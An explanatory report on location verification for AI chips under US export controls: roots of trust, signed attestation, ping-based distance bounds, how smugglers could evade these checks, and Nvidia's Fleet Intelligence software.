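# Software location checks and silicon roots of trust in AI chips, and how chip design lead times constrain treaty verification

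## Background on AI chips, their software and location checks

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 (Hopper generation) and the later B200 and B300 (Blackwell generation). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China and several other countries, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them. Location verification, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, has become a leading proposal for enforcing the restrictions. Some researchers also want chips to support treaty verification, which means giving states that distrust each other evidence they can accept that both sides are keeping an agreement on AI.

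Both ideas rely on reports from a machine that the inspected party possesses. How trustworthy such a report is depends on which part of the machine produces it and who can alter that part.

### The layers of a chip, from the outside in

Many people who use AI chips rent computing time from a cloud provider, which can change its terms, record-keeping and customers at any time. A chip's location therefore doesn't reveal who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, from Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. US rules mostly did not restrict such rentals until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced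 Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. No location check can reveal a breach of this rule, since the chip may be exactly where it should be.

The cloud service runs on host software, which consists of the server's operating system and, in most clouds, a hypervisor that divides one machine among several tenants. The machine's owner installs this software and can rewrite it at any time.

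The driver, the software that operates the chip, also runs on the host computer. Nvidia writes it, but the owner can replace it without having to reverse-engineer it. Nvidia first released the core of its Linux driver as open source in May 2022, and ADMIN Magazine's *NVIDIA Announces Full Transition to Open Source GPU Kernel Modules* reports that the company later made the open version its standard. Anyone with a server can read that code, change it and build a private version. If a location check ran only in the driver or another program on the host, an owner with modest skill could delete it or feed it false data.

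Firmware, the low-level code that runs on small control processors on the chip itself, is harder to alter. One of these processors, the GPU System Processor, handles start-up and management tasks that the driver once did. Its firmware comes in the same package as the driver, and according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, the installer puts the files in an ordinary folder on the host's disk. The owner therefore holds the firmware but cannot run an edited version, because the chip runs only code that carries Nvidia's digital signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that hardware protections prevent any change to firmware between loading and the next reset. Nvidia can change the firmware after sale by publishing an update, but the owner decides when to install it.

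At the bottom are the fixed circuits. In Hopper and Blackwell chips they include a dedicated security processor that starts as soon as the power comes on, before the host has any say. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out what happens next:

1. The security processor starts from code in read-only memory inside the GPU, and the driver waits for it to finish.
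2. The driver sends it a message giving the address of the next piece of firmware, the signature on that firmware and some start-up settings.
3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the firmware.
4. That firmware in turn checks and loads the code for the GPU System Processor.

The driver only delivers the file to the chip. A tampered driver can deliver the wrong file or none at all, but it cannot make the chip accept a file that fails the check.

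Once a chip is made, nobody, including Nvidia, can rewrite the first-stage code in its read-only memory or the identity key that the manufacturer fuses into each GPU. The circuits, key and first-stage code make up the silicon root of trust, on which every later security check on the chip depends. Correcting or extending it requires a new chip, whose design must be final at tape-out, when the designer sends it to the factory.

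Older chips have fewer of these security features. According to Nvidia, the V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, and the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper added the on-chip root of trust and a start-up process that the chip can later prove to an outsider. Security features therefore vary across the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in use at a given date. A check that needs Hopper's features cannot work on an A100, an Ampere chip that appears in several smuggling cases.

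### Keys, signatures and attestation

A digital signature is made with a private key, which stays secret, and checked with a matching public key, which anyone can have. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Nvidia signs firmware with its own private key. Each chip also has a private key, which it can use to sign statements about itself, called attestations. An attestation proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware to a remote party.

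Suppose a server in Tokyo needs to confirm that it is communicating with a particular H100 in Malaysia. The server picks a random number it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip as a challenge. The chip puts the nonce in a short report with measurements of the firmware it is running, signs the report and sends it back. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key and compares the measurements with the values the manufacturer has published for genuine firmware. It also checks that the report contains the nonce it sent, so that the chip's owner can't record one genuine reply and reuse it for years. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to the company's verification results, lists this check by name.

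A reply of this kind shows which chip answered and what firmware it was running, but not where the chip was. The server can learn something about the chip's location by timing the reply, since a signal takes time to travel. In ping-based location verification, trusted machines at known places, called landmark servers, send challenges and time the replies. These checks depend on the chip's private key staying secret. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an owner who could read the key could load it onto a second chip in a permitted country and let that chip answer for the first.

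### Why lawmakers asked about location first

US export controls on AI chips depend on the destination. The same server may be legal in Tokyo and illegal in Shenzhen, so a regulator who knows where a chip is has much of the information needed to enforce them. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to allow an export before the chip leaves. "Right now, there's no reliable way" for the agency to know where chips end up after the first export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

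The way AI chips are made and sold makes the problem worse, for two reasons that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, largely out of reach of US police. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it gets to its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. To detect diversion, BIS has trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional visits to overseas buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought suspicious, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a hidden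 tracker follows a particular shipment and is little help in locating a chip two years later.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing power, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100s) smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two simulations. One scales up known cases of diversion to allow for undetected ones, and the other multiplies the number of resellers in China by their likely sales.

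The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The weakest part of the calculation is the share of smuggling that becomes known, for which the researchers assumed a median of about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. They say they cannot tell from the evidence whether the rate is 10% or 80%. Other estimates are of the same order. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. This agreement is less reassuring because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

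The lower bound is better supported. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to test most of them, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. But finding the gap required a visit to Megaspeed's data centres, and a routine location check could have prompted questions earlier.

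Smaller cases keep appearing. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 B300 servers and named a senior Nvidia manager as its central figure (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). Because of the risk of diversion, the November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but it exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

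Location verification appeals to lawmakers because it could produce enforcement leads without an inspector at every site. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it would help enforcement by producing such leads and raising smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings have had too little attention. It also looked easy to introduce. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged that a software-only timing check was feasible soon and fairly cheap. Congress has been considering a mandate since May 2025, when the Chip Security Act, described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, was introduced. Nvidia has started to act without a mandate. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the company would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where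 its chips are.

### Two adversaries

A location check designed for export control has to withstand a smuggler who owns the chip, or controls the company that does, and wants it to appear to be somewhere else. The smuggler has full control of the host software and the driver, and can spend as long as they like alone with the hardware. Their main limit is money. Someone diverting 10,000 chips has to fool the check 10,000 times, so a defence that adds a few hundred dollars of work per chip, or a fair chance of arrest, may help even if an expert can beat it. The risk of arrest doesn't deter everyone in the supply chain, however. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, and the final owner there may not care who finds out. Middlemen outside China have the most to lose from discovery because they want to keep buying chips.

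A state opponent may own the chip, the data centre and perhaps the factory that made the chip. It can also put a national laboratory to work on a single device for a year. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale for classifying opponents. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not mind being seen. Most smuggling networks fall somewhere in the middle of this scale. A state that has signed a treaty would probably start there too, with a far larger budget, but could become openly adversarial as soon as it decided the treaty no longer suited it.

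The state also fears that the other side has hidden something in the chip. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, a model made for the Chinese market under earlier export rules. In a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said unnamed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator offered no technical evidence in the quoted statement, but the worry has a precedent. CNAS (2024) describes the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for government officials, and contrasts it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which uses similar techniques to protect the customer.

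These two adversaries call for different designs. Firmware that only Nvidia can sign helps against a smuggler because the chip's owner cannot change it. But to a Chinese military planner, the same arrangement means that an American company can change what runs on the chip and China cannot.

Today's chips were not designed mainly to resist either opponent. Nvidia built much of Hopper's security for confidential computing, which lets a tenant process data on a rented machine without letting the cloud operator read it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say this security should withstand basic physical attacks, but they put sophisticated ones out of scope. That scope is sensible for a bank renting GPUs from a reputable cloud, but it leaves open how well the chip would resist an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

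The central question is which assurances a manufacturer can add after sale, through software and firmware, and which its designers must build into the silicon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a mandate, concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware mechanisms, and that these mechanisms would probably need much more research. O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that work on existing chips where possible, because a significant redesign could take several years to reach production, and factories would keep making chips without it in the meantime.

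## How response time limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification relies on a limit that no chip owner can change: signals cannot travel faster than light. If a reply comes back soon enough, the chip that signed it must be nearby. An implementation outline from IAPS explains how such a system could work with existing chips. In simplified form, a check goes like this:

1. The owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmark servers, and the chip connects to one of them. Most GPUs cannot handle this exchange alone, so the host computer's main processor (CPU) passes messages back and forth.
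2. The first landmark gives the chip's network address to other landmarks near the place where the owner says the chip is.
3. Each landmark sends a fresh random number and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number, and the CPU sends the reply back.
5. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. It repeats the exchange about 20 times and keeps the shortest time.
6. The landmark converts that time into a greatest possible distance, which gives a circle on the map. The chip must be somewhere inside every landmark's circle.

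Congestion and detours can only lengthen a trip, so the landmark keeps the shortest time, which is closest to the true travel time.

It also matters that the landmark, not the chip, measures the response time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes how a chip that measures its own distance from public servers can be fooled. The owner of a private data centre can set up impostor servers beside the chip, which will then calculate that it is 5 milliseconds (ms) from Google. Best's remedy is to authenticate the servers as well.

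### From milliseconds to kilometres

The calculation for each landmark is:

**greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2**

Processing time is the time the chip spends producing its reply. Subtracting it from the response time leaves the travel time, which the formula halves because the signal goes out and back. The limit holds even if the two journeys take different routes, since together they cover at least twice the straight-line distance.

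Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a one-way distance of up to about 100 km.

Suppose a company registers an H100 at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and an investigator suspects that the chip is in Shenzhen, China. The nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur and 2,600 km from Shenzhen. If the reply takes 8 ms and the chip needs at least 2 ms to sign it, the signal travelled for at most 6 ms, so the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. It cannot be in Shenzhen, because the signal's round trip would take 26 ms even through a straight cable.

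The table gives some other possible results. The timings are illustrative.

| Situation | Round trip | Processing time subtracted | Greatest distance from Singapore | Can the landmark rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in Kuala Lumpur, good connection | 8 ms | 2 ms | 600 km | Yes |
| Same chip, processing time unknown | 8 ms | 0 ms | 800 km | Yes |
| Same chip, 25 ms of extra delay | 33 ms | 2 ms | 3,100 km | No |
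| Chip in Shenzhen, ideal cable | 28 ms | 2 ms | 2,600 km | No |
| Chip in Shenzhen, ordinary route | 45 ms | 2 ms | 4,300 km | No |

A quick reply rules out Shenzhen but doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. A 600 km circle around Singapore also contains Singapore and much of Sumatra. If the owner moved the chip from Johor, at Malaysia's southern tip, to a data centre across the strait in Singapore, this landmark would probably not detect the move. A slow reply is inconclusive, because a chip that hasn't been moved can reply as slowly as a smuggled one if its connection is bad.

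An owner might use a radio or satellite link instead of fibre. Light in a vacuum travels 300,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of 150 km. At that speed, a signal from Singapore could reach Shenzhen and return in just over 17 ms. A regulator who wanted to be certain that a chip was not in Shenzhen could therefore require a round-trip travel time below 17 ms. The chip in Kuala Lumpur would still pass easily, but after some experiments with real ping times, IAPS estimated that legitimate chips might fail a test based on vacuum speed more than half the time.

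### Time spent on the reply

The landmark can time the whole exchange but cannot measure how long the chip took to sign. If it subtracts 5 ms for processing but the owner has found a way to get a signature in 1 ms, the chip could be 400 km beyond the calculated bound. The safe rule is to subtract only the shortest time in which any chip of that model could reply, or nothing at all. Each millisecond of processing left unsubtracted then adds about 100 km to the bound.

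Whether a few milliseconds of uncertainty matter depends on geography. In the Malaysian example, they don't, because the gap between an honest reply and the fastest possible reply from Shenzhen is nearly 20 ms. But the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. For a data centre on the nearest stretch of Taiwan's coast, with a landmark beside it, only a reply within about 1.3 ms would rule out mainland China, and one millisecond of unexplained delay would use up most of that time.

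Slow replies can make the method useless, as a proposal in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) illustrates. The proposal is to identify a chip without relying on a private key, which its owner might extract. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences make the order in which they succeed vary from chip to chip, and the order also changes with each challenge. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

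However, each run took about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation in that time is 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could also overclock the chip (run it faster than its rated speed) and use the time saved to move it farther away. The fingerprint could support a useful distance check only if its running time were predictable to a small fraction of 1%.

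A dedicated reply circuit would only sign the challenge and send it back, probably in well under a millisecond and in nearly the same time on every chip. Semiconductor Engineering describes adding a security layer to AI chips for this purpose, and Best says Rambus already makes security processors that can handle network traffic themselves. If such a processor had its own network connection, it could also bypass the host's CPU.

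Such a circuit would tighten the bound, but often only slightly, because most of the excess delay comes from the network. IAPS used real ping data between data centres in Osaka and Tokyo, about 400 km apart, where the one-way time of 4.665 ms gave a bound of 933 km. That measurement involved no AI chip, so a faster chip could not have improved it. A dedicated circuit would help most where a landmark is within about 100 km of the chip and a border is close. It would also have to be designed into the chip from the start.

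Firmware could achieve some of the same gain on existing chips. If the chip and the landmark agreed on a secret beforehand, the timed reply would need only a short calculation instead of a full signature. The secret would have to stay inside the GPU, because a CPU that held it could answer on the GPU's behalf.

### Added delay and false alarms

To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, the owner would have to make its replies arrive faster, which is hard. Software on the host can delay replies indefinitely, but this only enlarges the circle of possible locations, which still contains the chip. Virtual private networks (VPNs) and other detours have the same effect. AI Frontiers notes that heavy delay could stretch the possible area across the whole globe, which would itself be a warning sign.

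This protection works only if the system uses response time as an upper limit on the chip's distance from each landmark. Many geolocation systems instead combine several response times to estimate a single location, and an owner can shift that estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which such attacks shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

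Calibration creates another weakness. Landmarks can time one another to learn how fast the local internet usually is, and then draw smaller circles than the physical limit alone would give. The IAPS outline proposes a curve that covers about 95% of the observed pairs of landmarks, but the other 5% were farther apart than the curve allowed.

An owner could exploit this by renting dark fibre, which is cable that carries no other traffic. Replies would then arrive sooner than the calibration predicts, making the chip look closer than it is. IAPS put the rent at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a line covering the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen would cost between $160,000 and $2.4 million a month. That is too much for a few servers but might be affordable for a cluster of 10,000 chips. The method does not work if the landmark calculates distance using the full speed of light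 in fibre, because even a private cable from Shenzhen cannot deliver a reply in under 26 ms.

Using the physical limit causes more false alarms, because internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks and often takes an indirect route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to a website hosted in New York and found that it travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Some routes are much worse. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. The formula converts 356 ms to a limit of 35,600 km, which covers the entire planet.

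A chip on a connection like that would fail the check wherever it was, and so would every other chip in the building, because they share the connection. False alarms would therefore tend to affect whole data centres at once, and a regulator might resolve thousands of them with one enquiry.

The IAPS outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists. It also suggests examining the route the messages took and asking the internet provider about it. Repeating the measurements helps when congestion is temporary, but if the route is always indirect, a closer landmark is needed. IAPS would place landmarks most densely near the borders of restricted countries, including in Taiwan and South Korea.

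A chip may also fail to reply because a firewall blocks the challenge or because the chip is switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the check therefore reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses. This is a serious gap because a smuggler may divert chips before anyone plugs them in. The regulator would learn only that the chips had never reported from their destination, and would need a record of when they should have.

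### Tests on real machines

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers successfully demonstrated the signed exchange on Nvidia H100 AI chips. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so the test needed no specially built servers. The demonstration is good evidence that the method can run on existing hardware, but not that it can locate a chip precisely, because the article gives no response times, distances or error rates.

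*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a June 2026 experiment that provides better evidence on distance. The experiment tested whether a rented server with an Nvidia B200 was at the provider's stated site. Probes in RIPE Atlas, a public worldwide measurement network that publishes its probes' coordinates, timed connections to an open port on the server.

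Of the 169 probes that got an answer, one recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location, so the researchers discarded it. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest probe recorded 0.79 ms, which by the formula puts the server within 79 km of it.

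Precision depended heavily on the distance to the nearest landmark. For a rented V100 in an area with fewer probes, 167 landmarks again ruled out all 11 decoys but placed the machine only within 270 km of its declared site. In an earlier test of a machine in Sofia, the tightest of the timings to 30 reference points gave a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and Reykjavik remained a possible location.

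These results show that the public internet can support a tight bound when landmarks are close. They don't show that a signed check would do as well, because Alpay and Alpay timed replies from the server's network port, not the GPU, and their timings include no signing delay. A dishonest provider could also have put a small computer at the claimed site to answer the probes while the GPU sat elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay also took a separate timing fingerprint of the GPU, and they argue that combining it with the network test would defeat a stand-in. But the network test did not time the fingerprint, so it located whichever machine answered the connection. The discarded probe also shows why an enforcement system needs landmarks with verified locations.

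Earlier research suggests how many landmarks a wider system would need. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a timing method that tolerates some dishonest participants and located machines to within 100 km across much of the area tested. According to the IAPS outline, that took 450 landmarks in the United States, while another team achieved similar precision in Europe with 80. Neither result came from AI chips. The method needs to tolerate dishonest landmarks because a state could take some of them over. IAPS cites work in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

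### Comparison with inspections and other methods

In its September 2026 report, CSET judged location methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, told Tavenner that the researchers considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation. The geolocation methods were ping-based checks, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

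Ping-based location checks are far less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but data-centre walls can block the signal, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake it for about $200.

To compare the two methods that passed, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Tavenner reports that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. This consistency suggests that the result does not depend on one convenient assumption about prices. However, the detection figures come from a model, and regulators do not yet use timing checks to enforce export controls. The comparison could change if smugglers found a cheap evasion method that the model left out.

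Avellar and Grunewald similarly rated both leading methods as highly effective, and considered timing checks much less intrusive. CSET rejected mail-in inspections, but Avellar and Grunewald gave their top effectiveness rating to short-notice requests for the return of randomly chosen chips. They rated video inspections lower, partly because an owner could fake the feed with AI.

Inspections can fail too. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. A timing check would have exposed the replicas because they could not have signed a challenge. But an inspector can find out why a chip has stopped replying, which a timing check cannot do. CSET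 therefore wants inspectors to follow up leads from ping-based checks.

### The cost of landmarks

IAPS researchers have produced two very different estimates. The first IAPS report assumed that several dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative. The whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

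A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, put the total cost at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. There are more landmarks than in the earlier estimate, partly because this version places them near major data centres around the world. The annual price per landmark is also about four to twelve times higher. Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could lower that price. But the IAPS outline recommends data centres with direct connections to ordinary internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.

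CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". That description fits the later estimate better than the earlier one, which would be trivial for a government, but it does not confirm either dollar figure. Even $12.5 million a year would be less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. That amount is also slightly less than the value of the GPUs in the 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced.

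Both IAPS estimates cover the landmarks but not the staff who would investigate alarms. The cost of that staff depends heavily on where the landmarks are. A few dozen landmarks might be enough to clear most chips in places far from China, such as Western Europe or South America, but near a restricted border, investigators would have to check many compliant data centres if the landmarks were sparse.

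## What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software checks

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, free software for companies that run its GPUs in data centres. The software can report where the chips are, but its everyday use is to alert operators to overheating, failing memory and idle machines. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it, so that BIS could audit the identity and location of their chips.

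### The agent and the service

Fleet Intelligence runs a small program, called the agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. The customer installs the agent and enrols the server with a token from Nvidia. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings.

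The agent is ordinary host software. Nvidia's *Architecture* traces the path of each reading from the GPU to the driver, then through two layers of Nvidia's management software to the agent. The server's owner controls everything on that path except the GPU itself.

By default, the agent sends health data every minute and an attestation every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. The operator can change these intervals or switch the attestation off. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects, most of which is maintenance data such as temperature, power use and memory errors. Only a few items matter for export control, chiefly each GPU's serial number and firmware version and the server's public IP address. The list includes no response times or coordinates. It includes detailed figures on how busy each GPU is, but these don't show whose work it is doing,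 so they are little help in enforcing the new rule on remote access.

### The daily attestation

An owner who altered the agent could make it report any serial number. The attestation is harder to fake because the GPU signs it. The agent forwards the GPU's signed measurements to a separate Nvidia attestation service, which checks them and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia adapted this process from its confidential-computing technology.

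When a server enrols, the agent also receives the address of a machine that issues nonces, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. This suggests each attestation uses a fresh nonce.

Passing attestation is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware took part in the exchange. However, when Nvidia released the product in May 2026, attestation worked only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper chips could enrol without it. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.4 extended monitoring to two older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace. The notes up to version 1.9 list no extension of attestation to older chips.

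The limitation for Hopper is in Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip, since researchers have already used H100s to sign replies to location challenges, as the previous section described. Until Nvidia adds attestation for Hopper, the software can identify an H100 only from unsigned data that the host supplies. It also has only unsigned host data to identify an A100.

### Where the location comes from

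Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the location of their chips, but its technical documents don't explain how the service determines that location. They describe a label called a compute zone, which groups servers at the same site. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the label comes from the customer's agent, and a server without a label appears as "Unassigned". The customer chooses the label at enrolment, so it records only where the customer says the server is.

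In December 2025, PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relayed a Reuters report of a different method, in which the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The estimate would be about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up an internet address in a database of known locations.

Nvidia's documentation does not confirm that the software uses a timing check. The release notes for version 1.5 mention latency, but as a measure of delays in Nvidia's own data pipeline, for troubleshooting. A timing check could still exist, because Nvidia's servers could time the agent's messages without the agent recording anything.

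If Nvidia does not time the replies, its service could show servers in the wrong country. Suppose a company buys B200 servers for Kuala Lumpur but runs them in Shenzhen. It enrols them with "Kuala Lumpur" as the compute zone and uses the agent's standard proxy setting to route their traffic through a computer in Malaysia. The manual documents both settings. The attestation passes because the GPUs are genuine. If the service relies on the label or on the address from which the traffic arrives, it will show the servers in Malaysia. A timed check from a landmark server in Singapore could not confirm that location, because replies from Shenzhen would take too long.

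The table shows how far each piece of information depends on the owner's honesty.

| Information | Where it comes from | Could the owner falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number | Host software, which reads it through the driver | Yes, by altering the agent |
| Signed measurements (Blackwell and Vera Rubin only) | The GPU | Not without the chip's private key |
| Public IP address | The server's internet connection | Probably, by using a proxy |
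| Compute zone | The customer, at enrolment | Yes, by entering another place |
| Time of last contact | Nvidia's service | No, but the owner can stop reporting |

Customers can also download an inventory report that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia's *Reports* says the signature lets any third party verify the document, which would suit an export audit. The signature proves that Nvidia produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, so a customer could not delete rows undetected before giving it to BIS. But Nvidia's service would still sign a report that contained a false compute zone. Customers can also limit a report to particular sites, dates or groups of machines, so an auditor would do better to get the full list directly from Nvidia.

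### From an optional service to a requirement

Nvidia first presented the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". A few months earlier, China's cyber regulator had questioned the company about tracking and remote shutdown. In the announcement, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. In a statement to Reuters, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, the company said that no feature of its GPUs allows Nvidia or anyone else to disable them remotely.

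Outsiders can look for a shutdown command in the agent's published code, but reading that code can't confirm the wider statement about the GPU, which also covers the chip's circuits and firmware.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if the service revealed smuggled GPUs in China, Nvidia could not switch them off because there is no kill switch, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

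Fleet Intelligence was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neocloud" providers, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use it. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. At the time, Congress was investigating how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

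The announcement gives no start date for the requirement and doesn't say whether it applies to chips already installed, how often chips must report or what happens if they stop. The requirement covers only one type of customer, and Nvidia appears to have companies like Megaspeed in mind. The front company in the Supermicro case might have avoided the requirement by saying it wanted the servers for its own use. It also doesn't cover server makers, distributors or resellers.

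Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than that. Nvidia has not broken the total down by country or chip generation, so it is unclear how many of these GPUs are in places with a high risk of diversion, or how many can sign an attestation. Owners enrolled these GPUs while the service was optional, and smugglers had no reason to enrol theirs.

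Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. The statement gives no example of a diverted chip that the software has found. Huang said that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed.

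### Chips that never enrol

Fleet Intelligence can report only on machines that someone has enrolled. A smuggler who receives servers in Shenzhen can leave the agent off them, and the GPUs will work normally without appearing in the service.

An investigator needs a separate list of every chip sold, with its serial number and intended location, to notice that some are missing from the list of enrolled machines. It isn't clear that anyone holds such a list. Nvidia knows what it made and who bought it first, but it may not know about later sales. The cloud provider knows where it put its own machines, but it is also the one being inspected. BIS should learn more about intended destinations now that exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need a licence, though it would still have to match each licence to individual chips. Nvidia's announcement does not say who would compare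 these records with the list of enrolled machines.

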